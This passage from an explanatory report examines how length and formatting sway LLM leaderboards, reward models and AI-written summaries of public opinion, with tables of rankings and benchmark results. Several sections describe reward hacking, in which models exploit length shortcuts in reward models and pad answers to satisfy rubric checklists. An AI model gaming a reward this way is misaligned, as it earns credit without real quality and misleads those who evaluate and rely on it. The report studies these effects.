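LMSYS measures each difference in proportion to the total, as (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*), and then normalises it. A difference of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) therefore counts for much more when the answers are short. The proportional difference is 20/1,020, or 0.02, for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 20/60, or 0.33, for answers of 40 and 20.

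| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has by far the largest weight. If normalising means dividing by the standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of votes between models of equal strength. An answer with one standard deviation more lists would win only about 51%.

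The weights for formatting are much larger when length is left out, because answers with more formatting tend to be longer. A leaderboard that corrected only for formatting would therefore attribute some of the effect of length to lists and bold type. The voters seem to differ from the LLM judges in Soumik's study, most of which responded more strongly to Markdown than to length. But Soumik compared formatted text with plain text, whereas LMSYS counts individual elements, so the results are not directly comparable.

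The next table gives the ranks of some models in the overall ranking, where several models can share a rank.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (August 2024) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
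| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Without the correction, two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tie had puzzled users who found Claude better in practice. With the correction, Llama 3.1 405B kept its overall rank and gained only one place on the harder prompts, from fourth to third, although LMSYS describes it as rising substantially. Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to seventh on those prompts.

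Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found a similar effect of length with newer models and a different group of voters. Its leaderboard occasionally asks registered users of a chat application to compare two answers. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth, while GPT-5 Chat and Claude Opus 4.1 moved from joint second to joint first.

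### Style control in 2026

Style control began as an alternative view of the ranking. An early 2025 table hosted by Hugging Face shows the ordinary rank first and the style-controlled rank in a separate column. In that table, a preview of Grok-3 ranked first without style control and third with it.

Style control now seems to be the standard for ranking text. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the company made an ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking the default for search-based answers, because style had different effects there. This exception implies that style control was the default for ordinary chat. Arena publishes rankings with and without style control for text, vision, search and documents, but only one version for its other leaderboards, such as those for web development, images and video.

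In an analysis of votes from April to July 2025, LMArena (2025) found the weights "fairly stable" over time. The company also released 140,000 of the conversations with length and formatting counts, so that other researchers can fit the weights themselves.

Arena has since used the same method for other biases. In May 2026 it began counting some votes from conversations that started with a single chosen model. In these votes, users favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each effect to the regression. A leaderboard for AI agents, launched in June 2026, relies less on votes and uses evidence such as whether people download the files an agent produces.

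### Does the correction remove earned credit?

A writer can often improve an answer by making it longer, so a correction that treats all answers as equally long may remove credit that the longer ones deserve. If length affects verdicts mainly through the information it adds, as Hu and colleagues argue, this could happen often.

Two hypothetical models on AlpacaEval each write answers as long as the baseline's on half of the instructions, winning 50% of the time, and longer answers on the other half, winning 80% of the time. The first model's longer answers add useful detail, and its judge is unbiased, while the second's add padding, and its judge is biased towards length. The correction reduces both models' win rates from 65% to about 50%, because the regression uses only lengths and verdicts, which are identical in the two cases. It therefore removes 15 points that the first model deserved,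 along with the 15 that the second gained from its judge's bias.

Arena's version uses one length weight for all models, so a model whose extra words are always useful loses as much credit for them as a model that pads its answers. AlpacaEval estimates a separate coefficient for each model, so it makes little correction if a model's longer answers do no better than its shorter ones. But if the longer answers do better because of their content, AlpacaEval still counts that gain as an effect of length.

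#### Why leaderboards correct anyway

Dubois and colleagues defend the correction partly by arguing that a leaderboard should compare models rather than prompts. GPT-4 Turbo gained 14 points on the original AlpacaEval just by being told to give more detail. Even if those longer answers were better, anyone could have obtained them by adding the same instruction. Ranking one model above another because its developer had built in that instruction would be misleading.

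This argument is good when a model writes at length on every question, but weaker when the model judges correctly which questions need a long answer. Instructing a model to be verbose in general does not teach it to do this, and both length control and the matching in AdapAlpaca can fail to reward a model that does.

Developers also have an incentive to exploit whatever a leaderboard rewards. In April 2025, the operators of Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick was customised "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The statement does not mention length, but it shows that the version a company enters in a leaderboard can differ from the one it releases. If longer answers win votes easily, a correction for length reduces the benefit of making answers longer.

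The higher correlation with Chatbot Arena is the best evidence that AlpacaEval's original ranking gave too much credit for length. If voters had thought the longer answers deserved all their wins, removing the effect of length should have lowered the correlation. But the comparison predates style control, so the Arena ranking also reflected some preference for length among voters. The result therefore suggests that the judge favored length more than the voters did, but it doesn't show that length deserves no credit. Removing only part of the effect might have improved the agreement further.

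*Style Outweighs Substance* reports that the preferences of LLM judges did not correlate with more concrete measures of model quality. This is another reason to doubt that longer answers win only because they are better. The finding applies to judges' preferences in general, though, and does not isolate the effect of length.

Arena publishes both rankings for text, so readers can choose which to use. Someone choosing a model for long research summaries may prefer the uncorrected ranking, since those users will want the detail, while someone choosing one for customer-service chat may prefer the corrected ranking. A large gap between a model's two ranks also indicates that its wins depend heavily on style.

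#### Measuring unnecessary length directly

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, avoid the problem by choosing prompts for which a short answer is enough. The 304 prompts in their benchmark are simple factual questions, requests for one line of code, or messages so vague that the best reply is a brief request for clarification. For each prompt, they wrote the shortest answer that is still correct and clear. A model's score on a prompt is the number of characters its answer has beyond the length of this one, or zero if its answer is the same length or shorter.

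If the shortest sufficient answer is "Paris", for example, "The capital of France is Paris." scores 26. The measure is strict, since few readers would object to a full sentence, but an answer of several paragraphs scores far higher. Among 76 models, the typical excess varied by about a factor of ten.

Extra words are hard to justify on such prompts. But the benchmark cannot replace length control, because most prompts people send to chatbots have no obvious shortest answer. It also does not measure whether the answer is correct, so a short wrong answer would score well. It is more useful as a check. If style control lowers a model's rank and the model also writes far too much on these prompts, padding more likely explains its earlier success.

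### What voting data cannot settle

LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational, and that some other factor may make an answer both longer and better. It gives the example of a model explaining its solution to a reasoning question step by step, which lengthens the answer and may also help the model reach the right result. The regression would count at least part of that advantage as an effect of length.

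The regression gives each model its own strength, so the length weight depends on how results vary when the same two models are compared on different prompts, and does not simply reflect a tendency of better models to write more. But a model may write more than usual on a prompt because it has more relevant information to give, or less because it refuses to answer or stops early. Either pattern would increase the length weight even if voters ignored length.

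Dubois and colleagues demonstrated how badly such a pattern can mislead a correction, which can overrate a poor model as well as underrate a good one. They took answers by GPT-4 and cut them to a few characters, except where the answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. These answers originally had a win rate of 3.7%. But almost all the bad answers were short, so a basic version of the regression attributed the losses to length and raised the win rate to 25.9%. To prevent this, the published version penalises large values of φ, so that the regression attributes results to the model's general strength where possible. This reduced the corrected win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the original figure.

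In Scale AI's data, users were also more likely to prefer an answer that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may associate the wait with more careful thought, but warns that unmeasured factors could be responsible. Slower models may give better answers in ways that the regression does not capture, and the same could be true of models that write more.

Adding more features to the regression does not remove this uncertainty. When Arena extended its method to cover how positive or negative an answer's tone was, it repeated the warning that tone might be linked to quality. A feature for the number of useful facts would help most, but someone would first have to decide which facts were useful to each user.

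An experiment could separate the two explanations. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. A trial could show some voters a model's original answer, others a padded version, and the rest a version with added useful detail, each against the same rival answer. If padding raised the win rate by about as much as the fitted weight predicts, style control would be removing a real bias. If only useful detail raised it, style control would be penalising models for giving better answers.

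## Reward models and verbosity learned in training

On a leaderboard, a preference for length affects only which models rank highest. When developers train a model on similar judgments, that preference can also change how the model writes. Experiments with open models have traced this effect from the judgments to the models' answers. Some recent reward models have the opposite bias and give lower scores to long answers even when the answers are correct.

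### From comparisons to longer answers

To train a model on preferences, developers first collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which one a person or an LLM judge preferred. For a prompt *x*, let *y*⁺ be the preferred answer and *y*⁻ the rejected one. Developers then fit a reward model *R*, which gives every answer a score, by minimising the average over all pairs of

−log logistic( *R*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *R*(*x*, *y*⁻) ).

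Developers train the reward model using the Bradley–Terry model from Arena's rankings, applied to single answers instead of whole systems. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores much higher than the rejected one. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

The training loss does not depend on why an answer won. Suppose the longer answer won in 60% of the pairs. A reward model that ignores the content and gives the longer answer 0.41 extra points reduces the average loss from 0.693 to 0.673, whether the longer answers were more useful or the judges were biased. Length is also much easier to detect than accuracy, so the model can use it as a shortcut where the content is hard to assess.

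The last step can magnify a slight preference. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard result that this training ideally multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to exp(*R*/β), where *R* is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. If judges prefer a long answer to a short one 60% of the time, the long one scores about 0.41 points more. When β is 0.1, that gap multiplies the odds of the long answer by about 58, so a model that was equally likely to write either answer would now write the long one 98% of the time. Real training stops short of this ideal, but a small bias in the data can still have a large effect.

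The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar length shortcuts when developers train for longer with direct preference optimisation, even though this method needs no separate reward model.

### How much early training gained from length

In the classic study, *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained a small Llama model on three sets of preferences: human judgments of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on the technical site Stack Exchange, and artificially generated preferences about conversations (RLCD).

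| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean length before training, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after training, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the original model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
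| Win rate over the original model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To estimate how much of the gain came from length, the researchers sorted answers into 20-token length bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, the reward rose almost entirely because the answers moved into longer bands. This estimate is rough because few answers from before training were similar in length to those from after it. When a stronger penalty kept the lengths closer together, 15% of the gain was not due to length.

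They then replaced the learned reward with a formula that depended only on length and peaked when an answer reached a target number of tokens. This reproduced three quarters of the gain over a 50% win rate on WebGPT, and all of it on the other two datasets. However, the judges were language models, which may favour length, so the win rates do not show that people would have found the answers better.

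Length alone does not fully explain those wins either. Singhal and colleagues also picked the longest of eight answers by the original model. These answers were longer than the ones from length-only training, but they won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD. The researchers suggest that the penalty for drifting from the original model discouraged repetitive filler, so the model had to reach its target length by being more descriptive, which would mean that some of the extra words were useful.

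The reward models also followed length much more closely than the human verdicts did. On WebGPT, people preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but reward correlated with length at 0.72. On most pairs, the reward models barely distinguished between the two answers. Their confident predictions, right or wrong, usually favoured the longer one.

Singhal and colleagues tested whether the data caused this by removing pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. The correlation disappeared on WebGPT and Stack Exchange but stayed at 0.62 on RLCD. Accuracy fell on all three datasets, and on WebGPT it went from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. But on Stack Exchange, the language model trained with the balanced data wrote 148 tokens on average instead of 257 and won 57% of comparisons against the one trained normally. This is good evidence that the balance of the preference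 data can determine how long a model's answers become.

### Newer reward models and overcorrection

*One Bias After Another* tested five reward models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Each problem came with a wrong answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171 words) and a verbose version of the correct answer (477 words). The paper measured how often each model scored the correct answer above the wrong one, before and after applying its own correction for length.

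| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Verbose, before | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise. Its 83.7% on verbose answers therefore reflects their length, not mathematical skill. After the correction, it performed at chance on both kinds, because the correction removed the length bias without adding mathematical ability.

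The four newer models had the opposite problem. Their accuracy fell by 7.5 to 25 percentage points when the correct answer was verbose. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. A lower score for a padded answer can be reasonable, but these models often scored a padded correct answer below a shorter wrong one. Developers who aim for no correlation between score and length can easily overcorrect because, as with LLM judges, this penalises length whenever longer answers are better on average.

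A small language model wrote the verbose versions and may have introduced mistakes that caused part of the drop. But the correction recovered most of the lost accuracy in three of the four newer models, which suggests that mistakes were not the main cause.

The correction works on the reward model's internal activations, the list of numbers that it computes from a text just before giving a score. The researchers average these numbers over verbose correct answers and over concise ones, and take the difference between the averages as a direction *p*, scaled to length one. For any new text with activations *h*, they use

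*h* − (*p* · *h*) *p*

instead, which removes the part of *h* that lies along *p*. This needs no retraining, and can move scores in either direction depending on the model's bias. It reduced average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

On the ordinary answers in RewardBench 2, all five reward models tended to give longer texts higher scores, with correlations of 0.61 for DeBERTa and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the others. So a reward model can penalise added words on a mathematics problem and still score longer answers higher in general, perhaps because they contain more information. A developer who looked only at the correlation might conclude that the newer models still favoured length, and make the overcorrection worse by correcting for length again.

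### Side effects of controlling length

A correction can also reduce length bias on average but fail when comparing answers to the same prompt. One earlier method estimates the typical score at each length and subtracts it. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), this raised the average score on the original RewardBench by 3.11 points across 33 reward models. When Lamparth and colleagues applied it to the five reward models above, the average correlation between length and reward, pooled over AlpacaEval prompts, fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, all four newer models now gave lower scores to longer answers. This matters because developers rely on such comparisons when they use a reward model to pick the best of several answers. The correction based on activations did better, improving the chosen answers for four of the five reward models.

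Developers can instead leave the reward model alone and subtract points for every token during training. Lamparth and colleagues tried this on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, using GRPO, a training method that compares several answers to the same prompt. At the highest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, but the share of trivia questions the model answered correctly in its own words fell from 56% to 41%. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, even though it had become worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes.

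A likely explanation is that expressing doubt takes words. Reward models already discourage it. In *One Bias After Another*, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty. A length penalty further discourages such admissions. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for removing biases in preference training and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out a shift to some other bias.

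The side effects may depend on how developers apply the penalty. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), training with ordinary GRPO doubled the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, an open model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a chat benchmark. With a reward that took length into account, the average was 1,178 tokens and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Better scores therefore do not require longer answers, although a chat benchmark might not detect a loss of accuracy like the one on trivia.

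Instructions are a simpler way to control verbosity, but their effect can be limited. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of AI-written code, describes a benchmark in which AI agents repeatedly extend their own programs. Instructions about quality made the code less verbose at the start but did not slow its later deterioration.

### How far chatbots exceed a sufficient answer

YapBench, a benchmark by Borisov and colleagues, estimates how much unnecessary text finished chatbots produce. It counts the characters in each answer beyond the length of the shortest sufficient answer. The prompts are 60 unclear or empty messages, 126 factual questions and 118 requests for a single line of code. A model's overall score is the average of its median excess in the three groups, so a few extremely long answers have little effect.

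| Model | Unclear messages | Factual questions | One line of code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 50 | 21 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 218 | 51 | 23 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 273 | 9 | 21 | 101 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 49 | 396 | 167 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 335 | 87 | 257 | 226 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 284 | 130 | 442 | 285 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 235 | 303 | 741 | 426 |
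| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 391 | 196 | 1,033 | 540 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

At about six characters per word, Claude Opus 4.5 typically added eight words to a factual answer, and Gemini 2.5 Pro added about 170 words to a line of code. Scores varied widely across the 76 models, but 62 of them fell between 85 and 560.

The same model can be brief on one kind of prompt and wordy on another. GPT-5 added almost nothing to factual answers but wrote a short paragraph in reply to unclear messages. When the whole prompt was "42", Gemini 3 Flash listed facts about the number, including its role in chemistry, baseball and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*.

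Newer models tended to score slightly worse, but the correlation between release date and score was only 0.21. With only 57 models whose release dates were known, that could easily be chance. Extended reasoning had no consistent effect on the visible answer's score. It barely changed the scores of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, halved DeepSeek V3.2's score and tripled Qwen-Plus's.

The paper dates from January 2026, so its scores do not cover models released since. Borisov and colleagues tested the models without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer can add to an application), so the same model may be briefer or wordier in a finished product. Some models also have a verbosity setting.

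### Other causes of long answers

Experiments on open models support each step from preference data to longer answers. The same process plausibly explains the wordiness of commercial chatbots, since preference training is now routine, but this is an inference because outsiders can rarely examine the data and reward models behind them. Preference training alone cannot explain why some chatbots exceed the length of a sufficient answer by ten times as much as others, because it is so widely used. The difference must come from how developers carry it out, or from something else in training.

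Some other causes of verbosity do not involve biased judgments. Developers often train models on problems where a program can check whether the answer is right. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites a finding that the training method GRPO can lengthen answers even then, especially wrong ones, because of a bias in the method itself.

Rewarding a model for meeting a checklist can also lengthen its answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model earned reward by meeting a list of criteria, and its average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Longer answers met more of the criteria that required something to be present, but length had almost no relationship with meeting criteria that required something to be absent. The study establishes only a correlation, but a simple explanation is that each added point is another chance to satisfy an item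 on the list. The extra text isn't necessarily padding, since an item may ask for something the reader needs.

### Length and factual errors

Longer answers can contain a larger share of errors. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, at lengths from 100 to 500 words. They split each answer into single facts and had a language model check these against Wikipedia and, where that failed, Google results. On a sample of 786 facts, the method's verdicts matched those of human checkers 89% of the time.

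Factual precision, the share of an answer's facts that the sources support, fell from 94.5% in 100-word biographies to 90.5% in 500-word ones. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. If the number of facts grows in proportion to length, a 500-word biography contains nearly five times as many correct facts as a 100-word one, but almost nine times as many errors. The longer version may be better or worse, depending on how much harm an error does.

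Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the decline. One was that early errors lead to later ones, so they put false details into the first sentence of each biography and had GPT-4o continue. Precision in the rest of the text hardly changed. The amount of text already written did not by itself lower precision either. Precision fell more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it covered several, which suggests that GPT-4o gives its most reliable facts first and turns to less certain ones as it runs out.

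This explanation applies to answers that grow by adding facts. Padding that only repeats correct statements introduces no new errors, so it should leave precision roughly unchanged. But a model that has to write 500 words about an obscure person may not have enough reliable facts to fill them. A reader who takes length as a sign of knowledge would then trust the longer answer more, even though it is less accurate.

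## Tests of summaries and other aggregation procedures

An organisation that receives thousands of contributions may use a language model to condense them into a few pages. In the earlier example, a tenth of the participants supplied 69% of the words, but a summary would not necessarily give them 69% of the space. A model could give equal space to each person or to each distinct point, or favour whatever comes first. Researchers have measured how well summaries represent minority opinions, individual speakers and political camps. No published experiment seems to have varied only the number of words used to express a view, so the evidence on length is indirect.

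### Longer passages in political summaries

The closest result comes from *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives* (Deas and McKeown, 2024). They tested 11 models, ranging from older summarisation systems to GPT-4o, on 907 sets of opinion passages about US politics. Each set had about ten passages and 1,300 tokens in total, with the left and the right about equally represented. The models wrote a one-sentence summary of each side.

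Deas and McKeown measured how much of each summary's wording came from each passage. A long passage is more likely to share words with the others, so in the analysis of length they counted only terms that appeared in a single passage. The models took more of these terms from longer passages, and the trend was weaker in summaries written by people. For ten of the 11 models, the difference between the longest and the shortest passages was statistically significant. Position had a larger effect than length, and every model drew most heavily on the first passage.

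A longer passage also has more unique terms. If a model picked terms at random from a 200-word passage and a 100-word passage, about two thirds would come from the longer one. The trend Deas and McKeown found was slight, so the short passages may even have had more influence per word. The passages also differed in content, and the longer ones may have made better points.

### Minority opinions

A much larger study, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), collected 3,000 opinions from the public by asking 300 people in the United States to answer each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people, six for each summary, wrote their own opinion on the question and rated the summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria, including representativeness, or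 how well it captured the rater's own opinion.

LLM judges given the same opinions and summaries were poor substitutes for these raters, as their ratings never correlated with the human ones above 0.4. The researchers therefore trained a small model on the human ratings. Its average correlation with the human ratings was about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers then used the trained judge to compare 18 summarising models.

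For two of the questions, they collected 1,000 new opinions each and asked the writers whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. All the models represented the writers who said yes less well than the others. The gap was as large as 0.08 on the question about tariffs and about 0.02 on the question about how AI changes people's lives. On the trained judge's scale of 0 to 1, a difference of 0.08 corresponds to about 0.64 points on the raters' five-point scale. It is also about the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models.

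The researchers also used software to identify the opinions that were most unusual in content. For most models, these scored lower too, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When the researchers divided the opinions at random into groups of the same sizes, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002. Unusual views and self-described minority views overlapped by less than 10%. One person made the unusual argument that tariffs help to restart conversations about race, but did not see this as a minority view.

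A summary has limited space, so it usually gives less of it to views that few people hold. This matters for short contributions because a single short comment may be the only source of an important fact, as in the flood channel example. But the main analysis did not compare short opinions with long ones, and such a comparison would be hard to interpret with this measure because short opinions could score higher simply by containing less to represent. A summary can easily capture all of "tariffs raise prices", but it is likely to lose some of the reasons in an opinion that gives five.

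### Speakers in the middle of a debate

Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, which contained 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers. To measure how well a summary represented a speaker, they had another model reconstruct that person's speech from the summary alone, then scored how similar the reconstruction was in meaning to the original. Speakers left out of the summary scored zero. Human annotators checked the reconstructions for 30 speakers and rated 96% of them accurate.

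The models first summarised each debate directly from the full text. In a two-level version, they reduced every speech to a fixed template with its issue, position, arguments, proposals and a few quotations. They then summarised each part of the template across all speeches and combined these summaries into one text. The table shows the average scores that the published regression coefficients predict for the first, middle and last speakers.

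| Model | Direct: first | Direct: middle | Direct: last | Two-level: first | Two-level: middle | Two-level: last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

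Direct summaries represented the middle speakers worst in every model except GPT-5. Phi-4 and Gemma left many of them out. Instructing the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly change this. The two-level method narrowed the gaps between speakers, but in the Claude models this was partly because it represented the first speakers less well. The choice of model mattered more than the method, since GPT-5's direct summaries represented middle speakers better than any other model's two-level summaries.

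Cunningham and colleagues also tried a simpler version, in which the model combined the individual speech summaries in a single step. They say that hierarchical methods reduced the bias in all models, but their coefficients support this only for the two-level version. In the two smallest models, the one-step version increased the advantage of the last speakers. For Phi-4, the predicted score was 0.55 for the last speaker and 0.08 for one in the middle.

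The regression did not include the length of the speeches. Debates in the European Parliament usually open with speakers who have a formal role, such as the member responsible for a report, and who often get more time than ordinary members. Length or status could therefore explain some of the advantage of speaking early. Length cannot explain the whole pattern, because the Claude models favoured early speakers and Phi-4 favoured late ones in the same debates. The two-level method might reduce any advantage of length, since it puts every speech into the same template before combining them, but testing this would require speeches with the same content but different lengths.

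#### When order matters

Other studies disagree about the effect of order. *ARC* (2025) examined which arguments models include when they summarise long legal cases. The models drew mostly on the beginning and end of a case, while human summaries of the same cases showed no fixed pattern. In a second collection of documents, the human summaries followed roughly the same pattern as the models. Favouring the beginning and end is therefore reasonable when writers put their main arguments there, but not when summarising a set of unrelated comments, which has no such structure.

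By contrast, the study of 3,000 opinions found no meaningful effect of order. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) also found none when 13 open models summarised groups of news articles totalling less than 5,000 words. The total length of the material does not fully explain the disagreement, because Deas and McKeown found strong effects of position in much shorter sets. The summaries in their study were only one sentence long, which may have forced the models to leave more out.

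Huang and colleagues used a classifier to label each sentence of a summary as left, centre or right, and found that the models gave too little space to centrist views. One of their five measures compares a summary with the political mix of its source articles, but none relates an article's length to the space it receives in the summary.

### Public comments summarised one at a time

In *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*, Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026) tested a different procedure, in which a model summarises each comment separately. This prevents a long comment from pushing a short one out of the summary, but the model can still summarise some comments less faithfully than others.

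The researchers took 182 comments on two environmental rules proposed by US agencies and added a sentence giving the writer's name and occupation. They varied the race and gender suggested by the name, and described the writer as either a financial analyst or a street vendor. Eight models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta produced over 106,000 summaries. The main measure was how close each summary was in meaning to the original comment.

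Only occupation had a consistent effect. When the same comment came from a street vendor, the summary was about 1% less similar to the original and its language was 0.7 school grades simpler. Part of this effect may arise because summaries repeat the writer's occupation, as one published example does. "Financial analyst" has three more syllables than "street vendor", and in the standard formula for reading level, three extra syllables in a 100-word summary add about 0.35 grades. Mentioning a street vendor could also lower the similarity score, because street vending has less to do with regulation than financial analysis does. Removing the occupation from the summaries before scoring them would show how much of the effect remains.

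Comments with clearer arguments, better structure and richer vocabulary also received more faithful summaries. Adding spelling and grammar mistakes made almost no difference. If this pattern is causal, a person who uses AI only to correct spelling would gain little, while one who uses it to develop and organise an argument might be represented more faithfully.

Kim and colleagues excluded comments with fewer than 50 words, so the study provides little evidence about very short comments. This removed 498 comments, equal to about a fifth of the number that were not near-duplicates. They balanced the rest between shorter and longer comments. In an exploratory test, the effect of occupation on similarity differed between the two groups (*p* < 0.001), but the published result does not show which group had the larger effect. The researchers did not rewrite any comment at a different length.

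They also reduced each set of near-duplicate comments to one example, which removed 6,923 of the 9,438 comments they had collected. This was sensible for an experiment on summaries. In a real consultation, the agency could no longer tell whether a view came from one person or from thousands using similar words, unless it kept a count.

### An experiment to isolate length

Testing the effect of length directly would not be difficult. The experimenter could start with 100 real comments of about 100 words each and choose one that makes a point none of the others make. A model would then summarise several versions of the collection, each with the chosen comment in the same place.

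| Version | Chosen comment | Other comments | What a comparison would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 words | 100 words each | Starting point |
| 2 | Padded to 500 words | As in version 1 | Whether padding helps its own writer (against 1) |
| 3 | 500 words with useful detail | As in version 1 | Whether detail helps more than padding (against 2) |
| 4 | 100 words | Ten padded by hand to 2,000 words | Whether other people's length crowds out the point (against 1) |
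| 5 | 100 words | The same ten redrafted by AI at 100 words | Whether AI wording has an effect of its own (against 1) |
| 6 | 100 words | The same ten redrafted by AI at 2,000 words | Whether long AI drafts crowd out the point (against 5) |

People who did not know which version they were reading would check whether each summary included the chosen point. The AI drafts would have to make the same points as the comments they replaced, and all summaries would have the same word limit. The experimenter would repeat the test with many topics and chosen comments, and vary the comments' positions.

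If the point normally appeared in half of the summaries, a test would need about 390 summaries for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40%. Using the same comments in every version could reduce that number. Human summarisers should also work on some of the collections, because they too may give more space to people who write more.

The two questions in this design can have different answers, because a model might ignore padding in the chosen comment but still leave the short comment out of its summary when ten others become very long. We cannot predict this from existing studies of LLM judges, because a judge usually compares two texts, while a summariser has to divide limited space among many.

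### Selecting points before summarising

Breaking contributions into separate points before summarizing them can weaken the link between their length and their influence. In *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries*, Padmakumar, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on 245 sets of ten news articles. A language model extracts the points from each article, a statistical method selects a varied subset, and the language model turns that subset into a summary.

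The statistical method, called a determinantal point process, makes it unlikely that two similar points are both chosen. In a simple case with two points of equal importance and similarity *s*, the probability of choosing both is proportional to

1 − *s*².

This is 0.19 for two nearly identical points (*s* = 0.9) and 0.96 for two quite different points (*s* = 0.2), so the method is about five times as likely to choose the different pair.

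Padmakumar and colleagues measured coverage as the share of questions about the articles that a reader could answer correctly from the summary. GPT-4o checked the answers, and its verdicts matched people's 86% of the time on whether the summary answered a question and 95% of the time on whether the answer was right.

| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
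| Summarise the articles directly | 33.2% | 55.2% | 47.8% | 24.3% |
| Extract points and use all of them | 34.7% | 54.4% | 56.8% | 34.6% |
| Extract points and let GPT-4o choose | 43.7% | 57.5% | 53.7% | 33.8% |
| Extract points and choose statistically | 47.1% | 58.1% | 59.2% | 36.5% |

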